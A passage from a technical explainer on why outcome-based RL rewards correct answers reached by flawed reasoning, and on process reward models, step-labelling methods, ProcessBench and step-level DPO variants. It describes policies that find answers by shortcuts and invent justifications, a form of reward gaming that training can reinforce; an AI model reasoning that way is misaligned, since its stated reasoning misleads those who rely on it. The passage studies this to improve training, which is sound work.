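Responses with incorrect reasoning receive −0.76 on average, consistent with the theorem. But the 30% of them that still reach the right answer receive +0.72, while the other 70% receive −1.39. Training on any response in the first group makes its mistakes more likely, as happened with solution B.

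The last row shows a more serious problem, because more sampling doesn't fix it. The 0.3 is an average over many kinds of mistake. Suppose one of them still leads to the right answer 80% of the time and is rare enough not to change the other numbers. Its average advantage is (0.8 − 0.66)/0.474 = +0.30, so training reinforces it. Wen and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail in this way. Pre-training may leave a model with a bias that is wrong but happens to give right answers, and outcome feedback may strengthen it.

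The theorem is consistent with the rewarded errors. It compares all correct reasoning with all incorrect reasoning, while training acts on particular mistakes, some of which lead to right answers often enough to exceed the threshold set by the policy's overall success rate.

This threshold moves with the policy's success rate. Early in training it is low, and guessing is a large improvement when the policy solves a multiple-choice question only 5% of the time. If the success rate rises to 85%, the error that leads to the right answer 80% of the time falls below the threshold, and training begins to remove the error. A mistake that always leads to the right answer never falls below the threshold.

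The theorem also allows the share of right answers with flawed reasoning to stay constant. In the example, 54% of rollouts reason correctly and get the right answer, and 12% are flawed positives, so 18% of the right answers are flawed. Suppose training eliminated every wrong answer and kept these two kinds of rollout in proportion. Correct reasoning would rise from 60% to 82% of all rollouts. The other 18% would still contain reasoning errors, but training would stop because every answer in each group would be right.

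Responses that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning often make the same mistake as responses that get the answer wrong. When penalising the wrong answers makes that mistake less likely, it becomes rarer among the right answers too, which can increase the proportion of right answers reached by sound reasoning.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) examines where training could end up. A policy that finds the answer by a shortcut and then makes up a justification gets the same reward as one that reasons properly, which Xu calls the "clever slacker" problem. When several behaviours tie for the best reward, even a small extra reward or penalty, such as a penalty for long responses, can switch the policy from one to another.

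### What happens in training

Researchers were measuring flawed reasoning behind correct answers before today's reasoning models existed. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on the word problems in GSM8K. In the outcome version, they repeatedly fine-tuned the model on its own solutions that had the right answer. In the process version, they fine-tuned it on solutions written by people, which gave it a target for every line. For each method, annotators then checked the steps for mistakes in solutions to 200 problems the model had answered correctly.

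At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem. The final answer came from either a majority vote or a vote weighted by a reward model.

| Training | How the answer was chosen | Wrong final answers | Reasoning errors among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome | reward model trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
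| Process | reward model trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process | reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

With majority voting, the two kinds of feedback gave almost the same accuracy, but the outcome-trained model made nearly twice as many reasoning errors (19.8% against 11.4%). These error rates are rough. Counting an error only when both annotators saw one gives 7.9% and 4.8%, while counting it when either did gives 31.7% and 18.0%.

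However, when Uesato and colleagues trained the outcome version of the model against a reward model instead of the answer key, reasoning errors fell to 5.5%, even though the reward model had learned only from final answers. The reward model's scores agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that spotting a bad step was easier for the reward model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may not carry over to other domains, because in mathematics a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer.

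Wen and colleagues tested their theory on a newer question, which is whether outcome feedback teaches a model to reason or just makes it quicker to find answers it could already reach. The usual measure is Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. Earlier researchers had found that an untrained base model often catches up with its trained version when K is large. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's late successes were flawed positives, so they introduced CoT-Pass@K, which also requires the reasoning to be correct. If $D$ of $G$ attempts at a problem pass both tests,

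$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K=1-\binom{G-D}{K}\bigg/\binom{G}{K}.$$

For Ann's pens, two of the four solutions have the right answer, so Pass@2 is 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83. Only solution A also has correct reasoning, so CoT-Pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

The study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on outcomes using DAPO, and an 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning in each response several times. The base model caught up on Pass@K, as before. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 for every K up to 1,024. The difference was much less clear on two easier benchmarks, and there was no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

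The AIME results are good evidence that outcome feedback improves reasoning as well as answers. But they depend on the judge and on a definition of correct reasoning that requires it to be complete. A base model that skips steps could fail to meet that definition without making a mistake.

The same experiments also show that the flaws disappear slowly. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the share of right answers with correct reasoning rose from the first steps. After 180 steps, the model got most of the easier training questions right nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still had flawed reasoning. Ding and colleagues saw even less progress in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose accuracy on the training problems rose steadily while the flawed share of its right answers stayed at around 30%. This is close to the case above in which wrong answers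 disappear but the proportions of right answers with sound and flawed reasoning stay the same.

Ding and colleagues also found that flawed positives can be useful at first. They are most common on problems that a model rarely solves, where there may be few fully correct responses to learn from. When flawed positives received the same reward as wrong answers in a trial run, the model's score on AIME 2024 improved more slowly than usual early in training but ended higher. This fits the moving threshold, since a shortcut that sometimes works is worth learning only while the policy has no better method.

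### Penalising flawed positives

To use this in training, Ding and colleagues needed an accurate judge that was fast enough to read every correct rollout. Qwen3-32B was too slow. A much smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, caught 97.9% of the flawed positives in a test set, but only 69.4% of the responses it flagged were flawed. Small judges like this one tended to flag trivial issues, such as unsimplified fractions.

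To improve the small model, the researchers had Qwen3-32B check a large collection of responses with correct answers, marking the first error in each response three times, and kept only the responses for which all three attempts agreed. The small model then earned +1 for correctly judging whether a response was flawed and −1 for judging wrongly. If it correctly called a response flawed but put the error in the wrong step, it lost the distance in steps divided by the number of steps in the response. Pointing to step 7 of 10 when the error was in step 4 earned 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so correctly guessing that a response was flawed without locating the error earned less than finding it. After training, the small model caught 91.4% of the flawed positives and 87.5% of its flags were right, slightly better overall than Qwen3-32B.

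The penalty gives wrong answers a reward of −1, flawed positives 0 by default, and fully correct responses +1. GRPO then subtracts the group mean, so a flawed positive gets a positive advantage if wrong answers outnumber fully correct responses and a negative one if fully correct responses outnumber wrong answers. For Ann's pens, the rewards for A, B, C and D are 1, 0, −1 and −1, and B still gets an advantage of +0.30. If D is replaced with a second copy of A, B's advantage becomes −0.30. Under plain outcome feedback, B's advantage would be +1 in the first group and +0.58 in the second. The penalty also produces an update when every answer in a group is right but some of the reasoning is flawed.

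With this penalty, the 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 38.9 to 42.4 on AIME 2024, from 29.5 to 33.5 on AIME 2025, and from 51.0 to 53.1 on GPQA-Diamond. The share of its right answers that came from flawed reasoning fell from 15.5% to 7.1%, from 10.9% to 1.7%, and from 45.7% to 42.0% on the same three benchmarks, in order. Training took less than 20% longer. The penalty helped least on multiple-choice questions, where the problem was worst, perhaps partly because the training problems were all mathematics.

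The gains in accuracy are stronger evidence than the fall in flawed reasoning, because accuracy is measured against an answer key. Qwen3-32B judged which reasoning was flawed, and it had also labelled the detector's training data, so the policy may partly have learned to avoid what that model marks as flawed. Human reviewers checked 60 correct responses from each version and found flawed reasoning in 15 before and 9 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

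Penalising flawed positives more harshly worked better in the smaller model. The baseline scored 32.1, and the score rose to 34.6 when flawed positives earned a reward of 1/3, to 36.8 at 0, and to 39.6 at −1/3. (These rewards follow from the formula in *FAPO*, which doesn't match the labels in its results table.) The early benefit of flawed positives therefore seems to justify less leniency than the default gives them.

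Penalising every invalid step may have a drawback for models that check their own work. Ding and colleagues count any invalid step as a flaw, along with heavy reliance on self-correction, and they consider their trained model's shorter responses an advantage. But a third of the errors that Yeadon and colleagues found in correct physics solutions were ones the model had either corrected or left in a line of reasoning it abandoned. Penalising those errors could teach a model to explore less or to stop acknowledging its mistakes.

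Lu and colleagues tested the damage from flawed positives more directly by fine-tuning copies of their model on 50,000 responses, with 0% to 30% flawed positives mixed in. On We-Math, a visual mathematics benchmark, the score fell from 63.1 with no flawed positives to 61.3 with 30%, compared with 59.1 before any fine-tuning. The score on a test of high-resolution images hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning can only use a response as an example to copy, so the effect might differ in reinforcement learning. In their reinforcement learning runs, using a reward model given a full worked solution produced an average score of 66.7 across eight benchmarks, compared with 64.7 using one given only the final answer.

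The reward model detected far more flawed positives when it was given the worked solution. From a set of known flawed positives, it detected 82% with the worked solution, 50% with only the final answer, and 46% with no reference. The 82% figure is somewhat inflated because Lu and colleagues built the set from responses that the same model had rejected when given the solution.

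## Where step-level labels come from and what they measure

To penalise a wrong step, a developer needs a label that marks it as wrong. These labels can come from people, from further rollouts or from another model's critique. Two sources can disagree even about solutions as short as B and D, and often both labels are correct because they measure different things.

### Labels from people

The best-known human step labels are in PRM800K, a dataset that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected at OpenAI for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote solutions to problems from the MATH dataset. People labelled a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to check, positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise. They saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, since a worked solution might have biased them towards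 one route. Except in an early phase of the project, they stopped at the first negative step.

The training set has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Before starting, each labeller had to match the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. To avoid spending this effort on obvious mistakes, the researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from their current PRM. In a smaller experiment, where a large PRM replaced the labellers, choosing solutions in a similar way made the labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient. Choosing solutions this way also means that ones like B, with a right answer and wrong steps, are rare in PRM800K.

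Even experts often disagree about where a solution goes wrong. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise to find the first error in solutions written by open models. Three experts read each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. The researchers threw out about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed. Among the flawed solutions they kept from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, the first three experts had agreed only 48% of the time, compared with 96% for correct solutions to grade-school problems.

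Labelling is at least as hard outside mathematics. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), two doctors reviewed 2,383 sentences from model-written arguments about surgical questions. Both doctors objected to 598 of the sentences and only one objected to another 479, so 44% of the sentences that drew an objection drew it from only one doctor. Clinicians working on a separate set of medical exam questions spent a median of 29 minutes on each.

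### Labels from further rollouts

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) labelled steps by sampling instead of having people read them. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a model called a completer finish it $k$ times, and checked the final answers. If $c$ of the $k$ attempts are right, the step's *soft* label is $c/k$. Its *hard* label is 1 if at least one attempt is right and 0 otherwise. They labelled about 440,000 solutions this way, with $k=8$.

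This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning an estimate from random samples, and eight samples is not many. If the completer's true success rate from some step is $p$, the standard error of the soft label is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{8}}\approx0.18$$

for a success rate of one half. Two steps with the same true value can easily get labels of 0.375 and 0.625. Halving the error takes four times as many completions.

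Hard labels have a different problem, which is that sampling more completions makes them more likely to mark a wrong step as correct. Suppose the completer still reaches the right answer 5% of the time after a wrong step, either by noticing the mistake or by luck. Hard labels would then mark that step correct 19% of the time with four completions, 34% with eight and 96% with 64. This fits the results in *Math-Shepherd*, which checked hard labels against 160 steps labelled by hand. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four completions and less accurate with more.

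A valid step can also be mislabelled as wrong if the completer can't build on it. If the completer succeeds only 10% of the time from a valid step, all eight attempts fail 43% of the time and the step gets a hard label of 0. Larger completers gave labels closer to the human ones, so the label partly reflects the completer's ability. Zheng and colleagues add that some successful attempts reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Among ProcessBench solutions with right answers, experts found errors in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems and 51.8% of those for Omni-MATH problems.

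The method also needs a lot of computation. Labelling every step of a 16-step solution with eight completions each takes 128 completions. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this with OmegaPRM, an algorithm that uses binary search to find the first error. It takes a solution with a wrong answer and runs completions from the midpoint. If any of them succeeds, the algorithm treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. Otherwise, it searches the first half. Sixteen steps then take four rounds, or 32 completions. For a solution of $M$ steps, with $k$ completions from each step tested, the number of completions grows with $k\log M$ instead of $kM$.

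OmegaPRM also stores the completions in a tree and starts new searches from them. With the same compute, it produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from labelling every step. Luo and colleagues call this a 75-fold gain in efficiency, but the gain in information is probably smaller because many of the labels come from solutions that share most of their text.

### Labels from a written critique

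A general language model can also act as the judge. Zheng and colleagues gave models a problem and a solution split into numbered paragraphs, and asked them to review each paragraph and then give the number of the first one with an error, or −1 if there was none. One solution, written by a small model, included the false equation $\cos\theta=\cos(180^\circ-\theta)$. The judge, an early reasoning model called QwQ-32B-Preview, tested the equation with $\theta=30^\circ$, found that the two sides had opposite signs, and correctly identified the paragraph.

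Prompting a judge in this way requires no step labels or extra training, and the critique gives a reason that a person can check, unlike a PRM's score or a count of successful rollouts. But the judge has to write a whole critique for each solution, while a PRM can score every step in one pass. For the open models, the researchers also took a majority vote over eight critiques.

When judges make mistakes, they typically miss real errors or object to harmless ones, such as the unsimplified fractions that small judges flagged in work by Ding and colleagues. A judge may also have to solve the problem to know whether a step is right, in which case it will tend to make mistakes on the same hard problems as the policy.

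### Valid, solvable or helpful

The sources above measure up to three properties of a step:

- *Validity* is whether the step is correct, given the steps before it. Human labels and critiques mostly measure this.
- *Solvability* is the chance of reaching the right answer from the text so far. Monte Carlo labels estimate it.
- *Progress* is how much the step changed that chance.

Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, distinguish judging the steps already written from predicting how the solution will end. They also show that a model can learn solvability from final answers alone, without extra rollouts from each step. Take a scorer $f$, and train it to predict the final verdict $y_i$ (1 or 0) from every partial solution. For one partial solution $s$, the squared error is

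$$\sum_{i:\,s\text{ begins response }i}\big(f(s)-y_i\big)^2,$$

and the value of $f(s)$ that minimises it is the average of those $y_i$. This is the share of responses beginning with $s$ that ended in the right answer.

Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPSV*, used such a scorer to produce progress labels. They compute the relative change in the score from one step to the next, $(f_{t+1}-f_t)/f_t$, and mark an error where the score falls by more than a threshold. In a test on arithmetic errors, where the two sides of an equals sign don't match, a threshold of 50% flagged 90% of the wrong steps (recall), and 85% of the flagged steps were wrong (precision). These errors are among the easiest to spot, so the figures may not hold for faulty arguments.

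The pens problem shows how far the measures can differ. In the earlier example, the policy succeeded 64% of the time overall, 5% of the time after a 6 and never after a 3. Suppose it succeeds 95% of the time once it has written the correct price of £8.

| Solution | Step | Valid? | Chance of £12 after the step | Change in that chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 12 ÷ 3 = 6 | no | 0.05 | −0.59 |
| B | 6 × 2 = 8 | no | 0.95 | +0.90 |
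| B | 20 − 8 = 12 | yes | 1 | +0.05 |
| D | 12 ÷ 3 = 3 | no | 0 | −0.64 |
| D | 3 × 2 = 6 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| D | 20 − 6 = 14 | yes | 0 | 0 |

Every measure catches the wrong division in both solutions, but they differ on the later steps. B's second step is false, but it gets the price right by accident, so it makes more progress than any other step in the table. D's second and third steps are valid but don't help Ann, because the wrong division has already ruined the solution.

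Labelling conventions can hide these differences. An annotator who stops at the first error gives B and D the same single negative label. When *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) uses ProcessBench's labels, it counts every step after the first error as wrong, which would give both solutions 0, 0, 0. ProcessBench marks only the first error because it is debatable whether later steps that follow from it are correct.

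The rollout-based measures also depend on which model continues the solution. If a stronger completer corrects the division nine times out of ten, the chance of reaching £12 after B's wrong first step becomes 0.9. At least one of eight completions will then almost certainly succeed, so the hard label will mark the step as correct. The soft label will be around 0.9, with a standard error of 0.11, which is hard to tell apart from the label of a perfect step.

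On D, the same strong completer causes the binary search to mark the wrong step. If the completer can still reach the right answer after the second step, the search treats the first two steps as correct. Since the finished response has the wrong answer, the search then marks 20 − 6 = 14 as the error, although the subtraction is valid. Better completers reach the right answer from valid steps more reliably, but the errors they can repair go undetected. This matters more for reasoning models than it did for the models of 2023, because reasoning models check and repair their own work.

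### The 2023 comparison of step and outcome labels

The main early evidence for step labels is Lightman and colleagues' experiment with PRM800K. They had a model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems from MATH, then used a process reward model (PRM) to pick one solution per problem. The PRM ranked solutions by multiplying together the probabilities that each step was correct. It picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, clearly more than majority voting or a reward model trained on outcomes. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM got 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

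However, the two reward models had learned from different data. The outcome model's training set was about ten times larger and had no solutions in common with PRM800K, which was full of persuasive wrong answers. So the researchers ran a second, smaller experiment, in which the large PRM took the place of the human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions, with up to 200 per problem, and varied only the labels:

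- step labels from the large PRM, up to the first error
- one label per solution from the large PRM, positive only if it accepted every step
- one label per solution from a check of the final answer.

The reward models were then compared on picking the best of 500 solutions to each test problem. Models trained on step labels did best at every training set size, and those trained on whole-solution labels from the large PRM did better than those trained on labels from the answer check. The answer check accepts solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, so part of its disadvantage comes from mislabelled solutions rather than from having only one label per solution.

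The researchers acknowledge that this makes it unclear which kind of whole-solution label to compare step labels with. They prefer the large PRM's whole-solution labels, because they think MATH overstates the problem of flawed positives, but they invite readers to draw their own conclusions. Step labels help in either comparison, and the choice mainly affects how much. The comparison with the PRM's whole-solution labels is the cleaner test of granularity, because the same PRM supplied both kinds of label and they differed only in whether they located the error.

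The result seems to conflict with Uesato and colleagues' earlier finding that step and outcome feedback gave similar accuracy on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to scale, since in their data a small amount of step feedback also did about as well as a large amount of outcome feedback.

People sometimes overstate the scope of this experiment. The researchers trained reward models to choose between finished solutions, but never trained the policy on the labels. They judged each choice by its final answer, so choosing solution B would have counted as a success. The solutions were also short, with one step per line, whereas today's reasoning models write long responses and correct themselves along the way.

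Later experiments found that rollout labels could beat PRM800K at the same task of choosing answers. Luo and colleagues used PRMs to weight a vote over 64 solutions from Gemini Pro. The vote was right on 69.4% of the MATH test problems with OmegaPRM labels, 67.6% with PRM800K and 67.2% without a PRM. *Math-Shepherd* also reports better results than PRM800K on MATH. It attributes them to a training set four times larger and to solutions that came from the kind of open model being tested, whereas PRM800K's came from GPT-4.

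At finding errors, the order is reversed.

### How accurately judges find the first error

ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions, some correct and some flawed. For each one, a judge has to name the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. A judge that rejects a flawed solution but names a different step gets no credit for it. The judge's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. A judge that never finds an error therefore scores 0, and one with 90% accuracy on correct solutions but only 10% on flawed ones scores 18 out of 100.

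These are some of the scores that Zheng and colleagues reported at the end of 2024:

| Judge | Method | Grade-school problems | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM | trained on rollout labels | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B PRM | trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | critique | 10.9 | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o | critique | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
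| QwQ-32B-Preview | critique | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | critique | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best judges can do today, but the pattern in the scores is more informative. Every judge in the table did worse on the harder problems, the weakest critic was nearly useless, and the two reasoning models, QwQ and o1-mini, were the best. Even o1-mini misjudged about one in eight solutions, assuming it was equally accurate on flawed and correct ones.

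The PRM trained on human labels also started from a newer mathematics model, so the gap between the two PRMs may not be due to the labels alone. The gap is still consistent with what the labels measure, because solvability helps a reward model pick out solutions that end in the right answer, while ProcessBench tests validity.

Newer comparisons hold more of the training fixed and also favour direct information about the steps. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) introduces a training method that scored 9.2% higher on ProcessBench than an ordinary PRM in the same set-up. But Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained on large-scale step annotation, had the best overall result, and a PRM trained on automatic pseudo-labels did very badly.

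Better automatic labels can close some of the gap. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* scores a step by how far it moves a model towards the reference answer, which is closer to measuring progress than solvability. These labels beat Monte Carlo labels on ProcessBench. They also do so by 21.87% on PRMBench, which, according to *GPRM* (2026), requires finding all the wrong steps, not only the first. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a PRM without step labels by distilling a general language model's judgments into it.

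Many PRMs output a number for each step, so scores on these benchmarks also depend on the threshold below which researchers count a step as an error. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses the change in a reward model's score from one step to the next, and chooses the exact method and threshold for each model based on that model's results on the grade-school part of ProcessBench. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a similar benchmark for logic and science, tunes the threshold for each subject on a set of labelled examples. A developer who wants to use a PRM on a new kind of problem may have no labelled examples for tuning the threshold.

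Evidence from outside mathematics is thinner. Recchia and colleagues tested models from early 2025, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on flawed solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming and Lojban, a constructed language. Results varied widely between datasets, and on some tasks human experts did better than the best model. The programming data also contains many flawed positives. GPT-4 explained why 648 programs were correct or faulty, and annotators found problems in half of the explanations that had the right verdict.

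### Where a step ends

All of these methods assume that a response is already divided into steps. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put one step on each line. Zheng and colleagues couldn't do this because their solutions came from twelve models. Some models broke lines in the middle of a thought, and others packed several inferences into one paragraph. Zheng and colleagues therefore had another model, Qwen2.5-72B, insert new paragraph breaks, and they dropped the solutions whose final answer changed in the process.

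Luo and colleagues' search cuts a solution into about 16 pieces of similar length, regardless of meaning. They found that line breaks often made little sense as boundaries anyway. The method worked for short solutions, but it would cut a 20,000-token response into pieces of about 1,250 tokens, and one piece could contain a mistake, its correction and two abandoned ideas. A single label for such a piece isn't much better than outcome feedback. Much smaller pieces can be too short to label, because a fragment like "so we could try" is neither valid nor invalid.

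The accuracy figures above also come from short solutions. ProcessBench solutions average between five and nine steps, and fewer than 10% in any of its four problem sets have 15 or more. A judge's score on ProcessBench is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on a reasoning model's full response.

### Whether a corrected error counts

Suppose a response starts with "12 ÷ 3 = 6", continues with "wait, 12 ÷ 3 = 4", and then carries on exactly like solution A. An annotator who stops at the first error gives it the same label as solution B. The chance of success falls from 0.64 to 0.05, a relative drop of 92%, so AutoPSV's rule also marks an error and labels every later step as wrong, including the correction.

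Plain progress labels handle this case better. With the success rates from the table, and a 90% chance of reaching £12 once the 4 is in place, the mistake gets −0.59 and the correction gets +0.85. The total is +0.26, the same as for writing 4 in the first place, so the policy isn't rewarded for making mistakes in order to fix them, or penalised overall for correcting one.

A dead end can also be free of errors. In one solution printed by Lightman and colleagues, the model has to find a number whose square leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23. It tries 3, which fails because its square is 9, and then 5, which works. Every statement in the failed attempt is true, and the PRM accepted all of it. "12 ÷ 3 = 6", by contrast, is an error because it is false.

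The most sensible rule for validity labels is probably to count a false step as an error only if the final argument depends on it. Under this rule, the corrected response has no errors, while B still has one at the division because its next line uses the 6. Yeadon and colleagues made a similar distinction between physics solutions that relied on a faulty argument and those with a harmless slip. *GPRM* describes Agent Error Bench, a test for AI agents in which the task is to find the earliest *critical* error, which may reflect the same distinction.

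This rule is hard to apply while a response is still being written. A PRM usually scores a step from the text up to that point, before it is settled whether anything will depend on the 6. A judge that reads the finished response can apply the rule, but it may have to read all 20,000 tokens before it can label the first step.

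## Preference pairs built from single steps

Developers can use step labels to train a policy without a reward model or reinforcement learning. They take two possible next steps after the same text, one good and one bad, and treat them as a preference pair. The argument for doing this depends on how DPO, the method from the first section that learns from pairs of responses, handles two long solutions.

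### What DPO learns from two long solutions

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For a response $y$ with steps $s_1,\dots,s_n$, DPO's implied reward is therefore a sum with one term per step:

$$\hat r(y)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_j\mid x,s_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_j\mid x,s_{<j})}.$$

The loss depends only on the difference between two such sums. If both responses begin with the same text, the terms for that text cancel and add nothing to the loss or its gradient.

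A check of the final answers gives four pairs from the solutions to Ann's problem:

| Pair | What cancels | More likely | Less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | everything up to "20 − 8 =" | 12 | 13 |
| A over D | "12 ÷ 3 =" | the rest of A, all correct | the wrong 3 and D's two valid later steps |
| B over C | "12 ÷ 3 =" | the wrong 6, a wrong multiplication, a correct subtraction | the correct 4, a correct multiplication, a wrong subtraction |
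| B over D | "12 ÷ 3 =" | the wrong 6, a wrong multiplication, a correct subtraction | the wrong 3 and D's two valid later steps |

A over C is the ideal pair because DPO compares 12 with 13 directly and leaves C's correct steps alone. With A over D, DPO pushes down the probability of the valid "3 × 2 = 6" with the same weight as that of the wrong division. A's second step contains some of the same symbols, but they follow a 4 in A and a 3 in D, so their terms don't cancel.

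A and B both end in £12, so they don't form a pair. DPO therefore never compares B's division with A's, and every pair that includes B treats it as the better response. At the start of training, all four pairs have equal weight. After "12 ÷ 3 =", together they raise the 6, lower the 3 and leave the 4 unchanged, exactly as GRPO did with the same four solutions.

Cancellation also requires identical tokens. If C had begun "Twelve divided by three is four", DPO would push the probability of that correct sentence down and the probability of A's version up. *Beyond Step Pruning* (Zhao, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes three responses from Qwen2.5-7B to a problem about a coefficient in the expansion of $(2+x)^{505}-x^{505}$, which all opened by proposing the binomial theorem in slightly different words. The paper argues that identical and paraphrased openings both confuse DPO, but identical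 openings cancel, so only paraphrased ones can. The resulting preferences about wording are noise that should partly average out over many pairs, and longer responses contain more of it.

### One good step against one bad step

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, apply the DPO loss to a single step. They treat the problem and the correct steps so far as the prompt, and the next step as the response. If the first error is at step $k$, the loss becomes

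$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_{\text{win}}\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_{\text{win}}\mid x,s_{<k})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_{\text{lose}}\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_{\text{lose}}\mid x,s_{<k})}\right)\right].$$

Here $s_{\text{lose}}$ is the wrong step and $s_{\text{win}}$ is a correct alternative. The formula leaves out the earlier steps, but they would have cancelled anyway, so its real effect is to remove everything *after* the step. The data is also better, because the two responses in each pair now share the same opening word for word.

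Building the pairs takes three stages:

1. The model solves problems in numbered steps, and the researchers keep the responses with wrong final answers.
2. A person or GPT-4 checks each response from the beginning and stops at the first error, which becomes $s_{\text{lose}}$.
3. The same model continues several times from the correct steps before the error. The researchers keep a continuation that reaches the right answer and use its first step as $s_{\text{win}}$.

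In one example, the model has to find the smallest positive $x$ for which $x+4609$ leaves the same remainder as 2104 when divided by 12. Its first three steps correctly show that $x$ must leave the same remainder as −2505. In the fourth step it claims that −2505 + 12 × 210 = 30, when the sum is 15. It then correctly reduces 30 to a remainder of 6 and gives 6 as its answer. In the preferred fourth step, the model divides −2505 by 12 and correctly finds a remainder of 3. Step-DPO penalises only the faulty fourth step, whereas ordinary DPO would also have penalised the valid reduction of 30 to 6, as it did with D's later steps.

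The two versions of that step also use different methods, so training on the pair teaches the model to prefer one method as well as correct arithmetic.

Training a 7-billion-parameter model on its own corrections raised its MATH score from 54.8% to 55.8%, while training it on GPT-4's corrections raised the score to 55.1%. Lai and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the very low probability the model initially gives GPT-4's wording, which is hard to raise through training.

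### Errors that Step-DPO misses

Step-DPO's pipeline corrects only solutions with wrong final answers, so it never corrects solution B, but it can use B as a source of "good" steps. To replace D's first step, the pipeline samples new solutions from the beginning. With the invented success rates used earlier, about one in 64 of the solutions that reach £12 starts with "12 ÷ 3 = 6". If the pipeline picked one of these, that step would become the preferred one. Lai and colleagues have a person or GPT-4 filter out such cases. The filter matters more on multiple-choice questions, where wrong reasoning reaches the right answer more often.

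The update also leaves out everything after the first error, so training does not address a second, unrelated mistake in the same response. Because every preferred step follows a correct prefix, training includes no examples of noticing a mistake and fixing it.

For models that do fix their mistakes, the first error may be the wrong one to penalise. For example, a response might include "12 ÷ 3 = 6", correct the result to 4, and then end with "20 − 8 = 13". Step-DPO would penalise the 6, which the model had already corrected, and ignore the 13, which made the final answer wrong.

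Other researchers object to using only the first error. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, point out that this approach ignores all the other steps and depends on people or GPT-4 to find the error. They train a process reward model without such labels and use its scores to weight every step in the chain. *CPL* (2024) argues that first-error pairs may be accurate but explore too few possible lines of reasoning. Its method includes an estimate of each step's advantage in the DPO loss.

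### Other ways to get a step-level signal

*Step-Controlled DPO* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) generates errors instead of searching for them. The method, SCDPO, takes a response with the right answer, cuts it after a random step, and has the model continue at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. The temperature starts at 1.1 and rises by 0.05 per step to at most 1.4, because a sudden increase made the model produce garbled text. A continuation with a wrong answer becomes the dispreferred response in the pair. For example, cutting solution A after its second step could produce C.

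SCDPO applies the loss only to the text after the cut. Ordinary DPO on the full responses would give the same result because the shared text before the cut cancels, so only the pairs differ. The pairs are easy to build because they need only an answer key. However, the error may come several steps after the cut, and the model may rarely make such errors at its normal temperature. The method also relies on correct answers coming from correct steps. Lu and colleagues checked 369 steps from 87 solutions with correct answers and found errors in only two, a far lower rate than researchers have found on harder problems.

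*Step-KTO* does without pairs. In that paper, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025) have Llama-3.1-70B mark each intermediate step right or wrong with the help of a worked solution, while a program checks the final answer. Let $r(s)$ be the log of how much more likely step $s$ has become since training began, and let $z_0$ be a measure of the policy's average drift from the reference model. The loss for one step is

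$$\ell(s)=\lambda-\lambda\,\sigma\big(\pm\beta\,(r(s)-z_0)\big),$$

with a plus sign for a right step, a minus sign for a wrong one, and a weight $\lambda$ that can differ between the two. A second term of the same form applies to the whole response and its final answer.

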